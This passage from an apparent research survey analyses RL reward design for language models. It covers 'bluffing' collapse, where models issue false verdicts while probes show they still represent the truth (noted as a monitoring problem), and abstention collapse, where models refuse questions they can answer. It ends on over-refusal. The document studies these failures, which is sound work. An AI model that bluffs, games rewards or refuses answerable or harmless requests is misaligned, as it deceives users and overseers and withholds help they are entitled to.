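No run with a payoff ratio above 1 ended collapsed, as predicted by comparing the ratio with 1, which requires no fitted constants. But this comparison was wrong in two ways. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 survived, and the code models needed a ratio well above 1 for honesty to become secure within the length of a run.

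The evidence is also thin in places, since every code run and most endpoints of these ranges rely on a single seed, and the runs lasted only 30 to 200 updates. We don't know whether the same threshold holds for much larger models, although the ingredients appear at a larger scale. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge competition programs, 85% of which were faulty. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model mostly stopped testing programs. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then made most of the reward for rejecting a program depend on finding inputs that break it. Under that reward, the model's success at finding such inputs rose from 41% to 63%.

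### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The simple comparison leaves out the prompts with correct programs, which are about half of the training prompts. "Correct" is the right answer to these, and every update that teaches the model to give that answer may also make it bluff more on buggy programs.

To include this effect, write $h$ for the probability that the model answers "buggy" on a given program. Bottman and Oblomkov show that the program's group pushes the log-odds of that verdict, on average, by an amount proportional to

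$$h(1-h)\times(\text{average reward for “buggy”}-\text{average reward for “correct”}).$$

The factor $h(1-h)$ is zero when the model always gives the same verdict, because the group then contains no differing verdicts to compare. The difference in rewards is $pr-b$ on a buggy program and $-c$ on a correct one, where $c$ is how much more the right verdict earns on a correct program. In the code task, $c$ equals $b$.

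Let $W_t$ be the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy programs and $W_o$ the same sum over the correct ones. Let $\tilde p$ be the success rate averaged over buggy programs with $h(1-h)$ as the weight, so that programs on which the model still wavers count most. Finally, let $s$ be the coupling: how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to how far an update on another buggy program moves it. The total push toward honesty on buggy programs is then proportional to

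$$W_t(\tilde p r-b)-s\,W_o\,c,$$

which is positive exactly when

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{s\,W_o\,c}{W_t\,b}.$$

$\kappa$ is the extra margin honesty needs to overcome the pull of the correct programs. The derivation treats an update as a small step and replaces each program's effect on another with the average for their pair of classes.

The model's gradients before training give an estimate of the coupling, which was 0.89 for the coder, 0.99 for Phi and 1.03 for the model on two-level logic problems. A value near 1 means that an update moves the verdict by about the same amount on every prompt, as if a single parameter set it for both classes. The same sharing of parameters created the valley in the two-trait example. For both code models, the condition for honesty to rise from the first update works out to a payoff ratio of about 2.1.

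But $\kappa$ doesn't stay that large. As the model becomes consistent on correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and the pull weakens until only the comparison of $pr$ with $b$ matters. A run with a payoff ratio between 1 and $1+\kappa$ should therefore become less honest at first and recover later, if enough attempts remain.

On two-level logic problems, the dip was mild. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to between 94% and 98%. The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to zero by update 30 and had recovered only to 39% by update 100. Phi's share fell from 65% to 7% and was at 49% after 200 updates. Either run would have looked like a collapse if it had been stopped at update 40.

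The turn also comes later than the condition alone predicts. In five logic runs, $1+\kappa$ fell to $\tilde pr/b$ between updates 11 and 18, but honesty in the training samples kept falling until updates 29 to 34. Part of the delay comes from the optimizer, which moves the model along a running average of past gradients, so early gradients that favored bluffing still affect later updates. Even after accounting for this, the predicted turn is four to eight updates too early.

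To test whether correct programs cause the dip, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder on buggy programs alone, at the same ratio of 1.25. After ten updates, it called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% in the run that included correct programs. By update 30, however, it also called every correct program buggy. The correct programs had caused the dip, but they had also kept the model from calling every program buggy.

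*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this in models that repair code. Zhan and colleagues trained models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters only on buggy programs, with a reward for passing tests, and then asked them to fix correct programs. The smallest model left 31% of these programs alone before training and 19% after it. The larger models also edited correct code more often after training. But training only on buggy programs doesn't make this inevitable. When Zhan and colleagues did so with an added reward for changing only the lines that needed it, the smallest model left 48% of the correct programs alone.

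### Paying too much for honesty

The simple comparison suggests that a larger $r$ is always better. But the coupling also works in the other direction. If $s'$ measures how far updates on buggy programs move the verdict on correct ones, the push toward "buggy" on correct programs is proportional to $s'W_t(\tilde pr-b)-W_oc$. It becomes positive when

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\frac{W_o\,c}{s'\,W_t\,b}.$$

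Above this ceiling, the model learns to find fault with correct programs. Based on the measured couplings, the ceiling is a payoff ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models.

| Share of correct programs that the model calls correct | Before training | Update 100, ratio 2 | Update 100, ratio 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen coder | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models did well on the honesty measure, calling 93% and 87% of buggy programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, the shares were 74% and 66%, so a developer who looked only at buggy programs would have chosen the run at a ratio of 3.

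For the code models, the ceiling is barely above 2.1, the ratio at which honesty should rise from the start, so almost no setting avoids the early dip without also producing false alarms. The experiment can't distinguish the two predictions because both values fall between the tested ratios of 2 and 3. On the logic task, the estimated ceiling for the two-level model is near 4, above every ratio in the experiment, and the highest ratios reduced accuracy on derivable problems by only a point or two.

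### How some runs recovered below the threshold

The success rate $p$ also changes during training. Successful attempts earn more than failed ones, so the model gets better at them as long as it keeps making them. When the payoff ratio starts slightly below 1, bluffs become more common while attempts become more successful, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race. If $p$ passes $b/r$ while the model still makes enough attempts, honest attempts become common again. Otherwise the attempts die out, and the model can no longer improve at them.

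The lottery control rewards honest verdicts at random, so better attempts get no extra reward, which removes the second half of the race. After training, Bottman and Oblomkov graded the lottery runs' attempts with the real checker. At ratios above 1, where attempts stayed common, 77% were valid at the end, the same as at the start. In the matching runs with the real checker, 86% and 87% were valid.

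Nine matched pairs of runs were below the threshold. With the checker, five runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed, while all nine runs with the lottery collapsed. If the kind of reward made no difference, a split this uneven in survival would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. However, four of the five survivors come from a single setting, the two-level logic task at a ratio of 0.95.

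In that setting, all four seeds trained with the checker first dropped sharply, to lows between 6% and 48% honest, before ending at 68% to 85%. By the last ten updates, the share of attempts that were valid was 12 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Comparing the same problems before and after training, Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 of those points to greater skill and about one to the model choosing easier problems.

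At a ratio of 0.93, one of two seeds survived 100 updates. No one could have predicted which one from early measurements, because the two were equally honest and equally successful in their attempts through update 30, and the one that later recovered fell faster at first.

A simulation can still estimate the odds of recovery. Bottman and Oblomkov based theirs on the condition above and also assumed that skill grows in proportion to the share of attempts, then levels off. They set its constants using only runs at other ratios. In the simulation, a run with the checker had no chance of recovering at a ratio of 0.80, a 15% to 59% chance at 0.93, and a near-certain chance at 0.95 given 160 updates. The range at 0.93 is wide because they used two different assumptions about how the optimizer's steps scale.

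Before running three-level problems at 0.92, they also recorded a prediction that each run with the checker would have a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker survived, and all three lottery runs collapsed. The runs with the checker still ended much more honest, at 20% to 47%, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs.

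### Which collapses are failures to cross a valley?

A collapse counts as a failure to cross a reward valley only if the honest model would have earned more in the end. The table below compares rewards on underivable logic problems, where a bluff always earns 0.60. The column for improved skill uses models' success rates on new problems after training with the checker, which were 0.86 to 0.87 for two-level problems and 0.76 to 0.78 for three-level ones.

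| Proof depth and payoff ratio | Honest verdict, starting skill | Honest verdict, improved skill | Seeds that survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels, 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.63–0.64 | 4 of 4 |
| Two levels, 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62–0.63 | 1 of 2 |
| Two levels, 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.53–0.54 | 0 of 2 |
| Three levels, 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.63–0.65 | 0 of 3 |
| Three levels, 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.55–0.57 | 0 of 1 |

At 0.80, honesty earns less than bluffing even after the model has improved. On two-level problems, honest attempts would have to succeed 97% of the time to earn as much as bluffing, and no run came close. Because bluffing earns more at every skill level these models reached, a better route through training wouldn't help. With the same reward, a more capable model that could reach 97% would face a valley, where honesty earns less than bluffing until the model improves enough.

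In the three-level runs at 0.92, an honest model with the improved skill earns more than a bluffing one, but none of the three seeds reached that combination in 160 updates. Two of them ended at 36% and 47% honest, well above their low points, and might have reached it with more time.

The code runs that collapsed at a ratio of 0.95 were probably also stuck on the wrong side of a valley, but a shallow one. Code models trained at ratios of 1.25 and 2 ended with 77% to 81% of their counterexamples valid. At 0.95, a model with that skill would have earned about 0.31 or 0.32 by giving the honest verdict and 0.30 by bluffing, a difference within the uncertainty of the measurements.

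This valley doesn't quite match the simplest definition, in which each part of the intended behavior lowers the reward by itself. The intended behavior here has two parts, giving the honest verdict and being good at finding certificates. A model that gives the honest verdict without enough skill gets less reward than one that bluffs. But adding skill to a model that always bluffs leaves its reward unchanged, because the model never uses that skill. For the same reason, training gives the model no signal for improving it.

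The runs also started in the valley, not at the shortcut. Before training, the two-level model gave the honest verdict on 99% of underivable problems and the three-level model on 94%, but neither was skilled enough for that honesty to raise its reward. Training could move them out of the valley on either side.

### Train generously, then cut the reward

This suggests that a developer can first set the ratio high enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing at the model's current skill, then let training with the checker improve that skill. The developer can switch to the lower ratio once the model's current success rate times $r$ exceeds $b$ at that ratio.

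Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on three-level problems, using 200 updates of sharpening as the generous phase, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to the reward that had given the starting model a ratio of 0.92. In three runs from the sharpened model, honesty never fell below 67% at any evaluation and ended at 78% to 82%. In the runs that used this reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before recovering to 20% to 47% by the end.

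The comparison is not perfectly even. The sharpened model had 200 more training updates, and all three runs started from the same sharpened model. Sharpening also changes two things at once, since it makes the model consistent on derivable problems and better at certificates.

Two runs on two-level problems help to separate these effects. Both started with 100 updates at a ratio of 3, one with the checker and the other with the lottery. By the end of this phase both models were almost fully honest, but the success rate had risen to 0.87 with the checker and was still 0.76 with the lottery. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained both models with the checker, using the reward that had given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. The model that started with the checker stayed at least 89% honest, while the one that started with the lottery fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Greater skill therefore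 seems to have prevented the dip, though there is only one run of each kind.

In the run that stayed honest, bluffs rose from none to about 8% of answers on underivable problems between updates 21 and 60, then declined to about 2%. The model kept trying the shortcut after the switch, but by then its attempts earned more reward.

The second run also suggests that the rule for when to switch may be too cautious. The model's success rate at the switch gave it a ratio of only 0.93, but it still ended honest. Both tests used the logic task. The schedule hasn't been tried on code, where false alarms give a developer more reason to avoid a high ratio.

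### Does a collapsed model still represent the truth?

A model that answers "derivable" to every problem might have lost the ability to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe to the two-level starting model's activations just before it answers, and the probe told the two kinds of problem apart with 99% accuracy. They then applied the probe to the trained models without refitting it.

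In the ten collapsed models that came from this starting model, the probe still scored a random derivable problem higher than a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of underivable problems had all shifted toward "derivable", so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them. In the models that ended honest, including those that had fallen and recovered, the probe classified 91% to 99.6% of all problems correctly with the same cutoff.

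So the collapsed models still carry the information needed for the honest verdict, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call the behavior bluffing. The result doesn't show that the models use this information when they answer. It also poses a problem for monitoring, because a probe with a fixed cutoff would have matched most of the false verdicts. The probe worked less well on three-level problems, where it was only 90% accurate to begin with. The experiment didn't include the code models.

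### When the safe answer is "I don't know"

The math condition has the same payoffs in a different form. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward changes no advantage, and it turns these into a certain reward of $b=\lambda$ for abstaining and $r=1+\lambda$ for a correct answer. The threshold $pr=b$ then becomes

$$\lambda^*=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

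The starting model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold penalty is about 2.34. Developers often want a model to abstain, but the shortcut here is to claim ignorance of problems the model can solve. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar boundary in a maze task, where a policy learned something useful only if the reward for retreating to safety was below the policy's success rate.

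With penalties below the threshold, the model kept answering and abstained on at most 3% of test problems. At 1.25 times the threshold, it should have stopped answering if its skill had stayed the same. But within 40 updates its accuracy passed 75%, above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, and after 100 updates it still answered 94% of the problems. This looks like another race that the intended behavior won, though there was only one seed and no lottery run to compare it with.

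At four times the threshold, both seeds learned to abstain on at least 99% of problems. Answering every problem would have needed 90% accuracy to match the reward for abstaining, and the models reached only 80% and 77% before they nearly stopped answering. On average, then, the reward favored abstaining. But the models also abstained on every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight samples, and answering most of those would probably have earned more. If so, a model that answered only the problems it reliably solved would have outscored one that never answered, but training did not come close to that policy.

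## Why can rewarding "I don't know" make a model stop answering?

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two models with the same knowledge. One admits when it is unsure and never states a falsehood, while the other guesses instead and scores higher. They argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because developers optimize for such tests, and that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help while the main ones still penalize abstaining.

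The usual remedy is to penalize errors, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's math runs, with $+1$ for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and $0$ for abstaining. If the model's answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward for answering is

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda,$$

which is positive exactly when

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is Chow's threshold, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a recognition system should decline to decide. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 4.5 above 82%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

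### From answering everything to answering nothing

The intended behavior is selective answering, which requires the model both to tell the questions it knows the answers to from those it doesn't and to answer or abstain accordingly. The shortcut is to abstain on everything, which only requires making "I don't know" more likely on every prompt.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 20% of the training questions and only 25% of the time on the other 80%, and that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4.5.

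| Behavior | Average reward per question |
| --- | --- |
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Answer a random tenth of the questions | −0.24 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the well-known questions | +0.15 |

Selective answering, the intended behavior, gets the highest reward. But a model that starts by answering every question can get 94% of the possible improvement in reward just by switching to "I don't know" for all of them.

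A model that has stopped answering gains reward only if it both starts answering again and learns to tell well-known questions from the others. If it learns to tell them apart but still never answers, its reward stays at zero. If it starts answering without telling them apart, it loses reward. Answering increases its reward only when it answers well-known questions more than 17 times as often as the others.

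### How the push toward answering disappears

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze why training gets stuck there. Write $v$ for the log-odds that the model answers, so that it answers with probability $P=1/(1+e^{-v})$, and write $m$ for the expected reward of answering. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $v$ is

$$P(1-P)\,m.$$

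The factor $P(1-P)$ also weakened the updates in the bluffing experiment when a model always gave the same verdict. At $P=0.001$ it is about 0.001, so the push is 250 times weaker than at $P=0.5$.

One might expect the KL penalty to prevent this, since the starting model answers nearly everything. But its slope has the same factor. If $v_0$ is the starting model's log-odds of answering, the two forces together are

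$$P(1-P)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

As the model answers less often, the pull back toward the starting model weakens along with the reward signal. If all questions in the example shared one value of $v$, the two would balance at $\beta=0.01$ only after the log-odds of answering had fallen by about 236, where the chance of an answer is around one in $10^{101}$. The total penalty for never answering again is also small. For a model that starts out answering 88% of questions, it is about $2.1\beta$, or 0.02 of a reward point.

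An entropy bonus fails for the same reason. Standard training averages the KL penalty over the trained model's responses. Averaging over the starting model's responses would work better, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the trained model's probability of answering approaches zero.

The collapse also looks like steady improvement to a developer who watches only the reward curve, because the average reward stays negative but rises toward zero. Once answers are rare, $P$ falls at a rate proportional to $P^2$, so $P$ and the size of the average reward both shrink roughly as one over the training time.

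In Che and colleagues' analysis, a collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The questions share parameters, and the confidence signal that separates them has a limited range.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For example, if each question has its own log-odds, training on unknown questions can't lower the log-odds for known ones. With a weak KL penalty, the model then learns the decision given by Chow's threshold for each question.

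The limited range affects how a silent model could recover. To answer known questions 17 times as often as unknown ones, the model needs log-odds about 2.8 higher on the known ones. Che and colleagues show that near silence this gap grows at most with the logarithm of training time, so the time needed to recover grows exponentially with the gap required. In their simulations, a model with an unlimited signal recovered after about 10,000 units of training time, while one with a limited and weak signal still answered nothing after 10 million.

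### How group normalization replaces the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a further problem. Suppose that in a group of $G$ rollouts one answers, with reward $r$, and the rest abstain. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

$$\frac{r-r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\operatorname{sign}(r)\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The size of $r$ has canceled out. In a group of eight, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether the developer set the penalty at 1 or at 9. So once answers are rare, the effective penalty is always 1 and the effective threshold is 50%. Che and colleagues trained a small decision layer on data from a real model and confirmed that the size of the penalty made no difference to the updates when answers were rare.

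With a nominal penalty of 4.5, this affects questions the model would get right between 50% and 82% of the time. The optimizer lowers the model's answer rate on these questions when answers are common and raises it when they are rare. If each question had its own log-odds of being answered, the model would end up answering each one about once per group, so the group size would determine the answer rate.

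When the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight rollouts contain only abstentions and give no signal. Some training systems discard such groups and sample new ones until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this resampling leaves the expected push per rollout unchanged, so it can't fix the collapse.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports a related problem in a Qwen model that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. GRPO gave the model no signal on prompts where every rollout made the same wrong choice, and the model's decisions were about as good after training as before.

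### Silence on questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested their theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and short trivia questions. Before this training, the model's accuracy was between 15% and 35% on each of 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% on each of the rest. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5. The model had to begin with a symbol for either answering or refusing, a single token, so the researchers could read off the exact probability that it would answer. They left out the division by the standard deviation to rule it out as a cause of collapse.

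They then measured how often the model answered 500 other questions that it could answer well. In all three seeds, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. When the researchers forced the trained models to answer, 94% to 97% of the answers were right, so the models had stopped answering without losing their knowledge.

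For comparison, Che and colleagues repeated the runs without the reward signal on the poorly known questions, but kept the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three seeds. So the silence on well-known questions came from updates on the poorly known ones, through shared parameters. The same coupling made honesty dip when correct programs were in the training mix. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the KL gradient was nearly zero, while the reward gradient in the comparison run had a length of 108.

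In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but eventually recovered. It was already cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain. Its probability of answering collapsed within ten updates, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, and recovered at some point between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering well-known questions ended at 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still declined many of them. The theory predicts this kind of late recovery, but a developer who stopped after a few hundred updates would have found a model that almost never answered.

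These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a full language model, which the proofs don't strictly cover, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose reward, and the models had to decide whether to answer in their first token. A model that can reason first and then decline in its own words may behave differently.

### Why other models kept answering

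*TruthRL* (2025) reports success with the same kind of reward, using GRPO and a penalty of 1. Over training, abstention rose on one group of questions and fell on another, as it should when a model learns to answer selectively. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used TruthRL's reward as a baseline for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was still answering questions with reasonable accuracy after 20 updates.

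Che and colleagues see no contradiction. Group normalization leaves a penalty of 1 unchanged, so that distortion disappears. The training questions may also have been easy enough that answering everything was worthwhile on average, either because of how they were selected or because the model was given retrieved documents. They didn't check this. They add that a rising average reward is no evidence against a collapse, but that doesn't apply to Pan and colleagues, who measured accuracy directly.

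A third team's results support the explanation based on average accuracy. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with the same reward on the factual questions in Natural Questions. Before training, only 41% of the Llama model's attempted answers and 34% of the Qwen model's were right, so answering everything would lose reward even with a penalty of 1. Both models quickly began to abstain more often. With a small batch size of 64, the Llama model came to abstain on every question and stopped learning. The table shows the reported results for this reward and for the paper's own method, also called KARL.

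| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama 8B, *TruthRL* reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Llama 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |
| Qwen 7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen 7B, *TruthRL* reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |
| Qwen 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +2.1 |

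The last column shows the score under the *TruthRL* reward. For Llama, KARL scores higher, so training directly on that reward missed a behavior that would have scored better. For Qwen, KARL scores lower because it gave 14.4 points more right answers but 19.1 points more wrong ones, and each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The reward can therefore favor a high abstention rate even when the model also loses right answers.

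### Exploring before abstaining

Gao and colleagues attribute the early surge in abstention to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Early in training, these make up most of the groups that affect abstention. Because of normalization, lowering the reward for abstaining has no effect in such a group unless it falls as low as the reward for a wrong answer. For example, if a wrong answer earns −1 and a group has five wrong answers and three abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.29 whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9.

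KARL therefore changes the reward depending on whether any rollout in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers get +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first stage of training, half of the data instead uses a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that reward, groups without a right answer give no signal, so the model can improve its answers without being pushed toward abstaining. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward on all the data.

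The mix of rewards in the first stage mattered at both extremes. Without the plain reward, the Llama model ended with 36.0% right answers and 50.0% abstentions. With only the plain reward, it stopped abstaining during the first stage and never started again, because no rollout in the second stage contained an "I don't know" for the optimizer to reinforce. Exploration in the first stage therefore has to preserve some of the behavior that the second stage is supposed to strengthen.

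KARL also moves the threshold for abstaining. If the model gets a question right one time in eight, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts, and when it does, KARL scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer. Under Chow's threshold with a penalty of 1, the model would abstain on that question. This difference probably explains some of the extra wrong answers in the Qwen run.

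Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, instead adjusts the advantage of abstentions. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the attempted answers in a group is right, TIAR adds $1-2\hat p$ to each abstention's advantage after normalization. This raises the advantage by 0.5 when a quarter of the attempts are right and lowers it by 0.5 when three quarters are. Adding the same term to the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points, because it raised the group average, which reduced the advantage of right answers on hard questions.

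The evidence for TIAR is weak. It beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, but chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 36% of the time, and each result comes from one run of 20 updates. TIAR also can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again, since it changes nothing in a group where every rollout abstains. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, it pushes the model harder toward abstaining.

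### Answering everything and reporting confidence

Che and colleagues recommend taking abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. Write $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one. The reward is

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, which is zero only when the reported confidence $c$ equals the true probability $q$. Because the model always answers, training keeps providing a signal about correctness, which would disappear if the model stopped answering.

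The weight $\alpha$ on correctness has to be large enough to reward improvements in accuracy. A model that is right with probability $q$ and reports its confidence accurately has an expected reward of $1+(\alpha-1)q+q^2$. With $\alpha=0$, a model that is right 40% of the time can raise its reward by becoming less accurate, since a reliably wrong answer is easy to predict. With $\alpha=1$, better accuracy always raises the reward, but only slightly on hard questions, where going from 0% to 10% accuracy adds 0.01. With $\alpha=2$, the same improvement adds 0.11.

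*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, a method of this kind whose reward corresponds to $\alpha=1$. When Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with it, accuracy on competition math peaked around update 400 and then declined, while the confidence reports kept improving. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reported only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The weak reward for accuracy is a plausible cause of the decline, though Arora and colleagues didn't try a higher weight.

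Che and colleagues used $\alpha=2$ on the same mix of trivia questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering. The share of well-known questions that the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the share ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%. A small layer that reads the model's internal state produced the confidence scores, so the result may not carry over to confidence that a model states in words.

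Requiring an answer also works poorly for tasks where an attempt does damage. For example, an agent about to delete files can't always act first and report its confidence afterwards.

### Tying the reward for giving up to the success rate

Arora and colleagues study such cases, where the model can fall back on a safe action instead of risking an error. They give a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for the fallback and 0 for an error. Here $c$ is a reward, not a confidence as before. These rewards are the error-penalty rewards on another scale. Adding $\lambda$ to each of the earlier rewards and dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives 1, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and 0, so $c$ equals Chow's threshold.

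In their maze task, the policy could look for the exit or walk down a clear passage to a safe square. With a fallback reward of 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. With 0.2, which was close to its initial success rate, it still found the exit sometimes but soon stopped improving. With 0.3 or more, it went to the safe square every time. Every maze had a reachable exit, so a better navigator would have earned more than any of these fallback rewards. An entropy bonus didn't help, as Che and colleagues' analysis would predict.

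Setting the fallback reward to a fraction of the current success rate, and raising it as the model improves, worked better than a fixed reward in the maze. On math problems, however, the language models stopped using the fallback. The 1.7-billion-parameter model used it in fewer than 0.5% of rollouts after about 260 updates. The 4-billion-parameter model first used it on about 30% of problems, then abruptly stopped around update 850 and ended with errors on about 57%. A likely reason is that the fallback is worth less than the average attempt, so answering everything gets more reward than abstaining on everything. Training now pushes the model toward answering instead of abstaining, and shared parameters carry that push to problems it can't solve.

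Arora and colleagues' own method, GracefulRL, changes the objective. If $p_S$ is the probability of success on a problem and $p_E$ the probability of an error, training maximizes

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E).$$

The slope of $\log p_S$ is the slope of $p_S$ divided by $p_S$. This division cancels the factor that makes the push toward success vanish when success is rare. In practice, the algorithm divides the weight of each success by the number of successes in the group, so one success among many fallbacks has a large effect.

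The change can lower the model's average reward. Suppose attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed probability $q$. If $q\ge c$, the objective is highest when the model always attempts the problem, as Chow's threshold prescribes. If $q<c$, the objective is highest when the model attempts it with probability $(1-c)/(1-q)$. With $c=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, the model attempts the problem a quarter of the time and earns an average reward of 0.65, while always falling back would earn 0.80. The attempts lower its average reward, but they can reveal when its success rate has improved.

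The method still needs some sampled rollouts to succeed. With $c=0.8$ in the maze, runs with 16 or 32 rollouts per update collapsed to the safe square, while runs with 64 did not. The proof that the signal survives applies to exact gradients, not to small samples.

Arora and colleagues trained one model to follow instructions about how cautious to be. On math problems from the AIME competition, the 4-billion-parameter model made errors 79.1% of the time under the boldest instruction and 8.9% under the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At the same error rate, it solved more problems than a model trained with RLCR that withheld its low-confidence answers.

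In Minesweeper, where opening the wrong square ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. A model trained with ordinary policy gradient on the same rewards never won or lost a game, because it learned to stop before finishing. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely also led the successful model to positions from which it could win.

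### What test scores can and can't tell

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. Che and colleagues report that when the test came out in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. The others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Che and colleagues calculate that if a model with a negative score abstains whenever its confidence is below some fixed level, training it under this scoring rule would at first make it answer less.

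These scores don't show whether a model abstains selectively. A model that gets 45 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 15 scores +5, as does one that gets 5 right and declines 95. A model that never answers scores zero, which would have matched or beaten all but three of the models at launch. A negative score could come from a reward that favors guessing, or from a run that started with a penalty for errors but in which the model stopped abstaining during training.

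An evaluator would have to make the model answer the questions it declined, as Che and colleagues did, to find out whether it was right to abstain. Abstaining was right if most of those answers are wrong, but if most are correct, the model has stopped answering questions it knows. Testing earlier checkpoints could then show whether training caused the change.

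## What makes consistent refusal hard to train?

A model refuses consistently if it declines harmful requests however they are worded and still answers harmless requests that resemble them. It can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that tests for over-refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, use prompts that sound risky but are harmless in context. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process is one example.

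Consistent refusal requires a model to recognize harm from what a request means, keep to that judgment through a long response, and give real help when the request is harmless. A model can also take shortcuts that don't require recognizing harm, either by complying with everything or by refusing whenever a prompt contains a surface cue, such as the word "exploit". Refusal also differs from saying "I don't know", since a model that refuses may know the answer.

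### What a half-trained recognizer earns

Suppose the reward is 1 for declining a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and 0 for either error. Suppose also that the harmless prompts contain the same alarming words as the harmful ones, so a model that refuses whenever it sees those words refuses everything. The table compares five behaviors, using made-up success rates.

| Behavior | Right on harmful prompts | Right on harmless prompts | Reward, 10% harmful | Reward, 50% harmful | Reward, 90% harmful |
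| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply with everything | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Refuse on surface cues | 100% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Steady partial recognizer | 60% | 70% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
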